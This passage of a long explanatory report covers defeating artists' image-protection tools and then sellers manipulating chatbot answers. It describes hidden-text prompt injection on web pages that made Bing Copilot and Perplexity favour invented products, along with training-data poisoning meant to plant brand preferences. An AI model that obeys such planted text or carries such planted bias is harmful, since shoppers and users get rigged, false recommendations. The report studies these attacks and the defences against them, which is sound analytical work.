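Glaze's developers repeated the attack and reported in reply that it largely removed the first version of the cloak and had some effect on version 2.0. They objected that the attack also destroys detail in the original picture, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art. Smooth, flat styles such as anime are more vulnerable. The developers released version 2.1 with added resistance to the attack. They also acknowledged that the other team's code produced better pictures than their own reconstruction of it, so their first tests had understated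 the attack's strength.

The two teams also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares its tool to spam filters and antivirus software, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a spam filter can improve before the next message arrives, but a picture an imitator has already downloaded keeps its old cloak.

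Whether an artist should use Glaze depends on what they would do without it. In the 2023 survey, 53 percent of the artists who posted online had reduced the work they showed there or expected to. If one of them starts posting again because of Glaze, their risk increases. An artist who has to advertise online anyway loses only some time and a little image quality by using the tool, as long as they don't rely on it.

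A cloak may still stop an imitator who won't bother to clean the pictures, but one person who does clean them can share the resulting imitation tool with many others. Januseva and Zarina (2025), in *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, describe an add-on that imitates the American comic artist Evan Stanley. Its maker said commissions cost too much and offered the file as a free alternative. People downloaded it almost a thousand times, and it produced more than 62,000 images. Nothing suggests that Stanley's pictures were cloaked, but if they had been, only the file's maker would have needed to remove the cloaks.

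### LightShed and Nightshade

Artists can download Glaze and Nightshade for free, and so can anyone who wants to defeat them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary pictures through the tools and used the results to train a model that takes any picture and tries to reproduce only the added changes. If the model finds enough of them, the system labels the picture as protected and subtracts the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this works because the changes have a more regular structure than the pictures that contain them.

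LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the Nightshade pictures in its tests and did not wrongly flag any unaltered ones. In the original Nightshade tests, the best general-purpose filter caught fewer than half of the poisoned pictures, and the rest were still enough to spoil the targeted concept. At that rate of detection, LightShed would miss two poisoned pictures in 10,000, so artists would have to place 500,000 poisoned pictures of dogs in the developer's collection to get 100 past it. To get the 20,000 needed to poison a new model past it, they would have to place 100 million.

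A developer with a tool like LightShed can remove the protective changes from pictures and train on them. If the tool could only detect protected pictures, a developer who discarded them would still keep the artist's work out of the model.

According to the University of Cambridge, where the lead author works, LightShed detects known poisoning techniques, so it might miss a new tool's changes until somebody trains it on examples. Any tool that reaches thousands of artists will provide those examples. A film studio that kept its poisoning software private would be harder to counter, though a developer that found clean copies of the studio's pictures could still learn from the differences.

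The researchers describe their work as a call for better protection. The LightShed project page offers the code only on request and for research, but a company with competent engineers could build something similar from the published description.

### The 2026 tests

Removing a cloak no longer takes specialist software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general image-editing models, including FLUX and GPT-4o, to remove the protection from pictures. They tested this on six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against face manipulation. They used Mist as the example of an artists' tool and did not test Glaze or Nightshade.

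In one test, researchers fine-tuned an older version of Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automatic classifier listed Van Gogh among its three most likely artists for 1.3 percent of the resulting images. When they first used FLUX to clean the paintings, the share rose to 74.6 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for a specialised removal method. However, the classifier rarely ranked Van Gogh first, and image generators can already imitate his style well.

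The second test used 100 cat pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, the dataset that LightShed's creators had also used. Fifteen people compared images from a generator trained on cleaned pictures with images from one trained on pictures that had never been protected. More than 80 percent of the time, they thought the images based on GPT-4o's cleaned pictures fitted the subject better. LightShed did badly in this test, so its success with Nightshade doesn't carry over to every tool.

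This test is weak evidence about artists. It measured whether an image looked like a cat, not whether it looked like one person's work, and a model that redraws a picture could improve the cat while losing the style. Participants also saw no clear difference in quality between images from unprotected pictures and images from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures, so there may have been little protection to remove.

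Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models were generally better at cleaning off protective changes, so the problem is likely to grow as these models improve. They also tried to strengthen two of the protections by using the cleaning model when creating the changes. The protection from a face-protection tool then survived cleaning on only 17 percent of a small set of pictures, and the protection from a tool that traces misuse of pictures did not survive at all.

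Even without cleaning, the same settings protect some pictures much better than others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods, again not including Glaze or Nightshade, to 300 artworks. They set a modest standard for protection, the level at which people judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or to be too distorted to use. With one setting for every picture, about 18 percent of the artworks fell short on two measures of style. Among the quarter hardest to protect, nearly half fell short.

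Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Kang and colleagues used this to build a predictor that runs a short version of the protection and then picks the weakest setting likely to work. With the changes equally visible on average, it cut the share of artworks below the standard to between 2 and 4 percent. It can also warn artists when no setting is likely to be enough. This addresses a complaint by Hönig and colleagues that artists had no way to check how vulnerable they were. If the imitator cleans the pictures thoroughly, few artworks meet the standard at any setting, and the predictor is useful mainly for this warning.

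Both 2026 studies measured protection mainly on generators that are several years old. They used newer models to remove the protective changes, not as the models those changes were supposed to mislead. The studies are therefore better evidence of how easily people can remove protection than of whether intact cloaks still work on the newest generators.

### Why publishing first is a disadvantage

An artist has to choose a protection before posting a picture and can't change copies that others have already saved. A developer can store those copies and wait for a better filter to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues argue that this makes the weakness permanent, because each new version of a tool protects only new uploads. Even if the artist replaces the picture, an internet archive may keep the older one. The Glaze team had already written in 2023 that a future method might leave previously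 protected art exposed.

The disadvantage is smaller for artists who produce a lot or whose style changes. In the 2023 Glaze survey, more than 40 percent of artists with work online expected the number of their pictures there to grow by at least a quarter within a year. More than 81 percent said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about someone copying their older styles. A cloak that lasts two or three years may therefore protect the work that matters most to these artists.

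Developers face a similar problem once they have trained a model, because they can't easily remove what it has learned from poisoned pictures. A filter that appears later doesn't repair the model. LightShed's creators announced it about 20 months after the Nightshade paper, and a developer that trained on poisoned pictures in between might have had to return to an older model. New poison can therefore do damage for a while, but only if enough artists use it before a filter appears.

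### Music

Researchers have proposed similar protection for audio, altering recordings to try to make them useless for training. Hönig and colleagues cite PosCUDA, a 2024 method intended to do this for whole collections of audio. They expect audio tools to have the same weaknesses as the image tools, but their experiments covered only images.

The argument from timing applies equally to music, because a musician can't recall a released recording any more than an illustrator can recall a picture. The measured results for pictures are harder to apply to music. The best cleaning method for pictures relied on an enlargement tool trained to redraw noisy images, and an imitator of music would need an equivalent for sound. The small numbers of poisoned images reported for Nightshade also came from tests on captioned pictures in which each concept was rare, so they don't show how many songs it would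 take to corrupt a music generator's output for a concept such as "cello". Musicians have good reason to doubt that a protected recording will stay protected, but much less evidence than illustrators about how quickly the protection would fail.

### What screening costs a developer

Poisoning can help creators just by making unlicensed pictures more expensive to use, so the cost of screening matters. Shan and colleagues point out that any filter for Nightshade would have to examine millions or billions of pictures, but they don't estimate what that would cost.

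The table gives rough estimates of the cost to a developer at three possible speeds, assuming graphics cards rent for $2 an hour.

| Pictures checked per second on one card | 600 million pictures | 5 billion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,300 | $28,000 |
| 10 | $33,000 | $280,000 |
| 1 | $330,000 | $2.8 million |

The faster speeds seem more likely, because the filter examines each picture once and doesn't generate a new one. Dataset builders already run each picture through a model that checks whether its caption fits, and a second check of similar size shouldn't change the budget much. Screening costs less than a thousandth of a cent per picture at 100 pictures a second, and about a twentieth of a cent at one per second. An artist couldn't live on licence fees low enough to compete with those costs.

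Staff would probably cost more than computing. Somebody has to notice each new version of a poisoning tool, produce examples and retrain the filter. One engineer at $300,000 a year would cost about 90 times as much as the cheapest screening run in the table. That expense would be minor for a large company but significant for a university group, unless somebody released a filter that everyone could share.

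Cleaning is more expensive than detection because a model has to redraw each picture. Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on only some of their pictures because of its price. But a developer needs to clean or discard only the pictures that the filter flags. If a million of 600 million pictures were poisoned, a developer who discarded them would lose one picture in 600. An imitator who wants one artist's style needs that artist's pictures and can't discard them, but has only about 20 to clean.

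Easy detection might help artists who mainly want developers to leave their work alone. Unlike a robots.txt file, the changes stay with a picture when a fan posts it elsewhere, so a developer that respects refusals could treat them as a request not to train on it. For that purpose, the changes need to be easy to detect but don't have to do any damage. They offer no protection against a developer that would rather remove them and use the picture.

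### Damage to commercial models

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on models that they had trained or updated themselves. None of the studies described here shows that poisoned pictures have damaged a commercial image generator. The nearest case is the 2023 test in which the Glaze team itself uploaded cloaked pictures to Scenario, and the service failed to copy the styles. This spoiled the customised models made from those uploads, not a model that other customers used.

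The lack of a known case is somewhat stronger evidence here than for covert product placement. A chatbot that slightly favours one brand looks normal, but millions of users would notice an image generator that drew cats when they asked for dogs. However, the developer would probably notice first and could go back to an earlier version without telling anyone. Poisoning could therefore have cost a company money without leaving any public sign.

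## What happens when every seller manipulates the answers

The desk maker's calculations have so far assumed that its rivals do nothing. But the $14 package is available to every desk maker, and a chatbot can put only one desk first. The evidence that competition will cancel the gains is much stronger than the evidence that this will remove the motive to manipulate answers.

### One manipulated page

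Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested one manipulated page and then several at once in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025; first version 2024). Their tests on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search service Perplexity date from early 2024, so they describe older versions of both. The team built 50 web pages about invented products and news, and on some of them hid text telling the model to recommend only the product on that page.

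Bing always recommended both of two similar invented cameras when neither page contained hidden text. Once one page did, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Bing was already recommending the manipulated camera every time, so its advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the other one less often.

When an invented camera competed with brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden text raised its recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 percent, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9 percent. The published table lists 57.9 percent for the real cameras both before and after the attack, which would suggest that the invented camera took no recommendations from them. But the 2024 version gave only one figure for the real cameras, so the team may have measured them only once.

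Microsoft added protections after the team reported its results in March 2024, and nobody can now repeat the tests exactly. The team also told the services to look at its own website, which guaranteed retrieval, the step where most planted pages fail. In one test without that instruction, the team hid a note on its laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. All 28 answers that drew on the page reflected the claim, but few other pages describe a small research group.

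### Four sellers at once

Nestaas and colleagues then gave the services four invented products to choose from, cameras for Bing and books for Perplexity, and raised the number of manipulated pages from none to four. They report that a seller facing manipulative rivals did better by manipulating too than by staying honest. Yet when all four pages were manipulated, the services recommended every product less often than when none were. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody did.

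The table illustrates the trap with two sellers and invented numbers, following the rules of a model in Xiyang Hu's *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025). Two desk makers share $100,000 of profit a quarter from a chatbot's users. An attack costs $5,000 and works half the time. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes all the customers. If both attacks succeed, the answers become so poor that 60 percent of the profit disappears and the sellers split the rest.

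| One seller's expected profit | Rival stays honest | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stays honest | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Seller attacks | $70,000 | $37,500 |

Attacking pays better in both columns, so both sellers attack and each earns $37,500 instead of $50,000. Li, the vendor, told CCTV that every client hopes the others won't use his company's "poison". These clients want the $70,000 that comes from attacking alone, but they are likely to end up with $37,500.

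The experiment may not fit this pattern perfectly. Its published charts give four changes in the recommendation rate for each system without explaining them. They appear to show what a seller gains by joining zero, one, two or three existing attackers. For Bing, the changes are 0, +32, +28 and −16 percentage points. If so, the last honest seller would lose by attacking, which contradicts the claim that attacking always benefits a seller. The final number may instead be the fall from no attackers to four, which would fit the claim. The second number is less ambiguous. On all four systems tested, a seller gained 17 to 32 points by joining one existing attacker.

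The final number also varied widely, from −5 points for Perplexity's default model to −99 for Claude 3 Opus, which users could select within Perplexity. When several pages were manipulated, Claude often declined to recommend anything. That may be better for shoppers than a rigged recommendation, but the sellers' manipulation had eliminated the recommendation they were competing for.

Honest sellers can sometimes benefit when their rivals all manipulate the answers. In a related test, the team let models choose between plugins (add-on tools that a model can call) for fetching news. One plugin promised a balanced selection from many publishers. The others each offered a single publisher and could make false claims in their descriptions. A single attacker could get Claude to choose its plugin, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the balanced plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly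 ignored the balanced plugin and kept choosing among the attackers, though less often as their number grew. Whether a seller benefits from staying honest therefore depends on how the model reacts to obvious manipulation.

### When sellers might hold back

Sellers face the same rivals every quarter, which gives them a reason for restraint that they wouldn't have in a single round. Hu considers two sellers who each stay honest until the other attacks, and then attack in every later round. With the numbers in the table, a seller that attacks first gains $20,000 once and then loses $12,500 in every later quarter. A seller therefore finds it worthwhile to hold back if it values a dollar earned next quarter at 62 cents or more today.

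In general, restraint can last if

d ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

where d is today's value of a dollar earned in the next round, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, c is its cost as a share of the total profit at stake in a round, and β is the fraction of that profit left when both attacks succeed. The next table gives the lowest value of d that allows restraint, with β at 0.4 as before.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Attack costs 5% of the profit at stake | Attack is free |
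|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0 (attacking gains nothing) | 0.94 |

Cheaper attacks make restraint harder in every row. So does a one-time cost, such as buying a program that writes promotional articles, because the seller can then keep attacking at no further cost. In the example, paying $5,000 once instead of every quarter raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.73. Restraint also becomes harder if users tolerate bad answers, since sellers then lose less when they all attack.

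A defence that cuts the success rate of attacks, p, from 90 to 50 percent raises the threshold in both columns. The temptation to attack falls in proportion to p, but the damage from two successful attacks falls with p², so the defence weakens the punishment faster than the temptation. A strong enough defence makes attacks unprofitable if they cost something, but if they are free, every cut in the success rate makes restraint harder, although the stakes also shrink. At 10 percent, a free attack earns a seller $5,000 once, and mutual attack costs each seller only $300 a quarter.

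Hu also describes defences that have no effect. A seller will avoid a stronger attack if it would bring more retaliation than it is worth, so the defence must limit attacks to below the strength the seller would choose anyway.

The right-hand column is probably closer to reality. Hu cites experiments on manipulating search rankings that cost about $15 to $450 to run, less than half a percent of a $100,000 market. Even so, two established firms could both hold back in the model, because a seller that wants a 20 percent yearly return values next quarter's dollar at about 96 cents, which is above every threshold in the table. But mutual attack can last just as long, since neither seller gains by stopping alone once both are attacking.

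The hundreds of thousands of promotional articles that Tang and colleagues found in China suggest that sellers usually don't hold back. One likely reason is the number of sellers. Suppose ten equal firms share the $100,000 and an attack costs $1,000. A lone attacker can take customers from nine rivals instead of one, and in the model the answers lose value only when all ten attacks succeed together, which almost never happens. To hold back, each firm would have to value next quarter's dollar at 98 cents, compared with 74 cents if there were two firms. In Hu's own version for larger groups, restraint becomes easier as attackers multiply, because they share the winnings. However, that version doesn't reproduce the two-seller profits when the group has two members, so the calculation here extends the two-seller rules instead.

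Sellers also differ in skill, cost and patience. Hu finds that whether restraint lasts depends on the seller most tempted to attack. If one desk maker's attacks work 80 percent of the time and the other's 40 percent, and attacking costs each firm $5,000, the stronger firm expects $55,400 when both attack. That is more than the $50,000 it expects when both are honest, so it no longer faces a dilemma, and no threat of retaliation can restrain it. The weaker firm expects only $15,400 when both attack, but it attacks anyway because staying honest would leave it with $10,000.

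### Newer tests with many sellers

Hidden instructions are an extreme method, and most GEO consists of rewriting or publishing ordinary text. Puerto and colleagues measured what happens as more sellers use such permitted methods. They took the two most effective methods, in the two subjects where these had worked best (retail and video games), and increased the share of competitors using them. The first sellers to adopt a method rose noticeably in the rankings, but their advantage shrank steadily as others followed and approached zero when everyone used it.

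A firm that starts optimising six months before its rivals still keeps what it earned in those months, and one that stays out while the others optimise falls behind. Suppose ten desk makers each pay $522 a quarter for the same keyword. Only the vendors are certain to gain, since they collect almost $21,000 a year while the desk makers together sell no more desks than before. But any desk maker that stops paying may lose customers.

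Even when every seller manipulates the answers, some can gain at others' expense. Newcomers can benefit: in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, the lowest-ranked page gained while the top one lost. Real contests may instead favour whoever acts first, as Thomas Germain did with his hot-dog title, though the BBC's coverage helped him. The case that the biggest spender wins is weaker. Hu's analysis of unequal sellers shows why a more effective attacker should win, but the Chinese firms that published more articles were no more likely to appear in answers.

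*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, argues that tests with a single seller can't predict what happens once a method spreads. It recommends applying the method to none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the competing pages, and measuring the effect on the pages left unchanged too. It notes that Nestaas and colleagues showed how manipulated pages interfere with one another after retrieval, not how a market of real websites would settle. The adoption tests by Puerto and colleagues are closer to the recommended design but cover only honest methods. A comparable test in which many sellers deceive a current chatbot would be more informative than either.

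### What repeated manipulation does to answers

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) found that sellers' efforts leave shoppers worse off rather than cancelling out. In its simulation, a supplier rewrote its product pages over five rounds to win citations, while the platform warned its model about manipulation and adjusted the warning. After the first rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals because small edits had grown into pages full of invented details and unsupported claims. The answers also became less useful than they had been with no manipulation.

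The simulation set a supplier against a platform, so it can't show how much rivalry between sellers adds. It does show that a seller pressed to keep adapting may drift from polishing its text to making things up. The team's mathematical model gives one reason why platforms may let this happen. If good pages use the same tricks as bad ones, penalising the tricks also buries useful information, so the platform's best response is a weaker penalty. Competition makes this overlap more likely, because it pushes honest sellers with good products to copy the others.

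Xu and colleagues propose changing what sellers compete over. Their platform credits facts it can check against the original page, such as a pair of earphones' battery life, but not additions such as "industry-leading". On a combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful, their method beat the best existing defence by an average of 12.1 points. A seller could still lie on the original page, since the check only compares the two versions.

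### Rivals who cannot see each other's moves

Restraint in Hu's model depends on each seller learning at the end of a round whether the other attacked. Hu calls this the best case for restraint and expects restraint to be harder when sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Retrieval manipulation often leaves a planted page that a rival can find, but the rival can't always trace the manipulation to that page. When Nestaas and colleagues hid text on one page to promote another, the attack worked on Bing at most a quarter of the time, but in 80 percent of the successes Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the hidden text.

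Training-data poisoning is much harder to detect. A rival can't search a private training set or tell why a new model favours Renault over Citroen. Even if it guessed correctly, its own planted text would have no effect until another model was trained. If a round lasts a year, a firm that wants a 20 percent return values a dollar in the next round at only 83 cents. Sellers would probably also suffer little joint damage if they all poisoned the data, since few users would abandon a chatbot for favouring a brand by two percentage points. Fear of retaliation would therefore do almost nothing to stop them.

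Cost holds sellers back. If rivals each spent the estimated $24,000 or more on a two-point shift, they might only cancel each other out. But neither cost nor retaliation restrains a seller whose GEO articles happen to end up in training data. If all the leading brands in a market publish such articles, a small maker that publishes none could fare worse in models' answers, even though nobody set out to poison the models.

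No one knows whether planted preferences cancel out. The training experiments described earlier planted praise for only one side of each pair, such as Citroen but not Renault. Researchers could apply the survey's design to training by planting praise for none, some and then all of the brands in a category, and checking whether brands without planted praise fall behind.

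## Whether platforms and the law can remove the profit

A penalty deters a seller if it costs more, on average, than the manipulation earns. In the break-even condition, the expected penalty is

F = q × L

where q is the chance of being caught and L is the loss that follows, including fines, damages, search traffic and customers. The desk maker assumed a 2 percent chance of losing $30,000. Suppose it buys the $14 package of planted posts every month, for $168 a year, and has a 5 percent chance of earning its $40,000. It then expects to make $1,832 before any penalty. If it would still lose $30,000 when caught, the chance of being caught has to exceed 6.1 percent before it gives up. Platforms and governments can raise either number, and in 2026 they tried to raise both.

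### Google's spam rules

On 15 May 2026 Google widened its written definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" in Google Search. The definition had previously covered only attempts to rank highly, according to Search Engine Land. Google says a site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, automatically or after a human review. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google called the change a clarification of existing rules.

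Those rules already cover several GEO methods. They ban hidden text, mass-produced pages that add nothing for readers, and expired domains bought to exploit their old standing. They also treat forum comments with promotional links as link spam. A comment that praises a keyboard without linking to it doesn't match that example, though the new wording about AI answers could cover it.

Google often announces a rule long before it can enforce it widely. In March 2024 it banned placing outside content on a trusted site to borrow that site's ranking. It began manual enforcement two months later and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. PPC Land writes that by May 2025, a year before the definition changed, marketers had noticed that AI Overviews repeated companies' "best of" lists about themselves.

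The first spam update after the change ran from 24 to 26 June 2026. *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) quotes Google calling it "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, but says it felt more widespread than usual. *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) notes that Google announced no new policies with it. Search Engine Journal also reports that Google has not explained how it will enforce the part of its policy on manipulating AI answers, and none of these accounts names a site that lost its ranking for doing so, so a seller has little basis for estimating q.

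L depends on where the seller publishes. A firm that posts fifty misleading articles on its own website risks its search traffic, which for many online shops is worth far more than their traffic from chatbots. If it instead plants comments on someone else's forum, a lower ranking would hurt the forum and leave the firm's own site unaffected. The penalty also applies only to Google Search, so another company's chatbot may still retrieve the page, and Common Crawl can still collect it for training.

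The penalty for articles on trusted sites now depends on where the person searching is. After talks with the European Commission, Google changed how it enforces its rule on borrowed rankings in the European Economic Area from 30 August, according to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Elsewhere, a reviewer can still impose a manual penalty on the offending pages. For European searches, Google may instead rank those pages separately from the rest of the site, so they lose the benefit of the site's reputation but are not punished further. This still removes most of what the seller paid for, but makes a failed attempt less harmful to the seller.

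### Moderation on Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit's rules prohibit spam, vote manipulation and the use of new accounts to get round a ban. Volunteer moderators enforce these rules and those of their own forums by deleting posts and banning accounts, and Reddit's staff can suspend an account across the whole site. Reddit publishes totals for the spam it removes, but it doesn't separate promotion aimed at chatbots from other spam, and the totals don't measure how much the moderators missed.

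One experiment suggests moderators can miss a lot. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum, some of them in the voices of invented people. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. The comments argued about opinions and sold nothing, and moderators might have spotted a product name more easily, but the planted text in the Cornell Tech tests also read like ordinary advice.

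Search Engine Journal reports that Google has added labels that give context to some Reddit material in AI Overviews. The labels may make readers more careful, but the seller loses only an account that took minutes to create.

Wikipedia's terms of use require anyone who edits for pay to disclose the employer and the client. Volunteers can delete an article, block the accounts involved and stop other editors from linking to a website. In 2015 they uncovered a group of undisclosed paid editors, named Orangemoody after one of its accounts. They blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, mostly about businesses and minor artists. Some of the businesses had paid for their articles and then received demands for more money to protect those articles. A client of such a group can lose its article and the fee it paid, and the public record of the investigation may embarrass it for years.

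Wikipedia is better than most sites at making promotion unprofitable for a business that wants a lasting article. It is less able to deter someone who wants text in a training set, because a snapshot of the site may include the text before a volunteer removes it.

### American, European and British law for sellers

Consumer law in all three places applies to what the seller publishes, whether shoppers read it themselves or get it from a chatbot that retrieved it or was trained on it, so a regulator doesn't have to prove how a chatbot learned a false claim.

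In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection with the seller that would affect how readers judge the recommendation. Since October 2024, the commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has also banned businesses from creating or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-written reviews, or to people who never used the product. A business may not buy such reviews about itself if it knew or should have known that they were false, or present a review website it controls as independent. Courts can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (the 2025 maximum) if the business knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule.

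The rule defines a consumer review as one published on a site, or part of a site, that exists to collect reviews, so a general Reddit thread may not qualify. But it also covers testimonials, which include promotional messages that readers are likely to take for a real customer's opinion. The thirteen words of praise in the Cornell Tech tests would probably fit that description if the restaurant's owner had posted them.

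The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not show that they misled anyone. These include paying for editorial content without making the payment clear, posing as a consumer, and submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements. When authorities in several countries jointly pursue a widespread infringement, national law must allow fines of at least 4 percent of the trader's turnover in those countries.

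In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews, reviews that conceal an incentive, and offering services that help traders obtain either, so a GEO vendor could be liable as well as its client. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

Truthful optimisation breaks none of these rules. The law is less clear about properly labelled promotional articles. Someone reading the article sees the label, but a chatbot may repeat the recommendation without it. The texts don't specify whether the seller is still responsible when somebody else's software removes the disclosure.

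### China's first cases

China already had rules on false advertising before the Apollo-9 broadcast in March 2026. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a lawyers' overview, lists the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law and the Advertising Law, which requires advertisements to be truthful and recognisable as advertising. But two days after the programme, Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that the country had no regulations specifically on GEO.

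Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, said the law did not settle whether feeding content to chatbots counts as advertising (陈, 2026, *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*). Shen compared this with paid search results, whose status was also unclear until the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer. Wei had found a hospital near the top of Baidu's results and spent almost 200,000 yuan on its treatment. After Wei's death, the authorities defined paid search as advertising and required labels.

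On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists data poisoning as one of seven targets in the first phase, alongside unregistered models and missing labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by 6 July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over 6 million pieces of content. The totals cover every kind of abuse and don't show how many cases involved poisoning.

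Two details in that account concern training directly. The authorities took down nine open datasets without saying what was wrong with them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, added checks for abnormal samples to its data collection and preparation.

On 3 June the market regulator published a guide to advertisements that cite rankings, surveys and similar evidence. 李, 倪 and colleagues (2026), in *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, describe it as the first of its kind. The guide makes it harder for a company to defend a claim to be "first" or "best" by narrowing the comparison. Such a claim loses an exemption from the ban on superlatives if it covers an area smaller than a province or a product category narrower than the official industry classification. A GEO article that ranks a clinic first in one city district would have trouble meeting that standard.

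In June, regulators in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan (about $7,300), the first known fine on a GEO firm. To improve its own position in AI answers, Baifu had advertised an invented score of 99.6, a 49 percent market share and a 99 percent renewal rate on several sites. Inspectors also found six award plaques that it had bought for 2,400 yuan (杨, 2026, *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*). Baifu could not prove that the results it advertised for its clients were real. It apologised, and said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

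In October Shenzhen's market regulator announced a fine, also 50,000 yuan, on a small GEO firm, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*. The firm had probed chatbots to learn what they tend to cite, then invented industry scores and posted them on several platforms. The regulator treated this as false promotion under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to 2 million yuan in serious cases.

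Neither report mentions a penalty for a client. A vendor may also earn back a 50,000 yuan fine quickly. One GEO firm in Jiangsu said it signed 20 to 30 brands a day, and monthly packages cost about 1,000 yuan, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告* (2026). If each new client bought one month, the fine would equal about two days' sales. The firm had a reason to exaggerate, but a vendor with a tenth of that business would still take in 50,000 yuan in about three weeks.

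The same article shows why higher penalties might be justified. A journalist paid a vendor 100 yuan to promote an invented cosmetic-surgery clinic, and half a day later a chatbot listed it first among reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi. The chatbot also said the clinic was 22 years old and qualified to perform the most complex operations.

### Two Chinese court judgments

A Chinese court has ruled on closely related conduct. A software company in Wuxi used AI to turn the names of competing inventory programs into questions, such as how well a given program works, and generated tens of thousands of articles to answer them. People who searched for a rival's software landed on the Wuxi company's website. The court found unfair competition and said the articles had polluted data, according to China National Radio's *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026). It awarded the rival 3,000 yuan (about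 $440), less than a third of a yuan per article.

The case concerned search results, not chatbots, but it may influence cases about GEO. China's Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), included it among nine model cases on 9 September and stressed that the Wuxi court had relied on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which applies to conduct that no specific article covers. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Anti-Unfair Competition* (2026) explains that model cases guide lower courts but do not bind them.

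In Hangzhou, a social media platform sued two companies that ran an AI tool for writing fake recommendations in the platform's style. The court held that the law protects the platform's collection of authentic posts as a competitive interest, and ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), according to Global Times' *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

A platform is in some ways better placed to sue than a rival seller. It loses a little from every fake post, it can see which accounts published them, and it doesn't have to prove that it lost a particular customer. The Hangzhou judgment also applies to the maker of the tool, whereas American policy has moved the other way. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission set aside an order it had obtained against Rytr, a company whose AI service could write reviews.

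### What Chinese scholars dispute

Scholars disagree about how large the gaps in Chinese law are. In Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), the law professor Zhao Binghao argues that legislators wrote the advertising and competition laws for traditional media and left liability, penalties and the definition of GEO abuse unsettled. Zhao wants new legislation and higher penalties.

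Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, reply that existing law is enough for the plainest cases. An invented ranking is false promotion as soon as someone publishes it, whether or not a chatbot cites it or a customer believes it. They think it is harder to prove that a seller unlawfully interfered with an AI service, since a chatbot that cites a false page may be working exactly as its developer intended. It is also hard to judge sellers who selectively repeat true statements. The two fines are consistent with this view, because both regulators punished invented claims.

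*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes testing GEO for truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A court could use this test to condemn a campaign of a thousand accurate but disguised articles, though no court is obliged to.

Chen and Zhu would put the main liability on a client that orders or knowingly tolerates false claims, and would hold a vendor liable for whatever it invents or helps to fake. AI developers would be liable only for what they could control and foresee. Their most practical proposal is that clients and vendors keep records of what they published, where and when. Without these records, an investigator who finds an article can rarely prove who paid for it.

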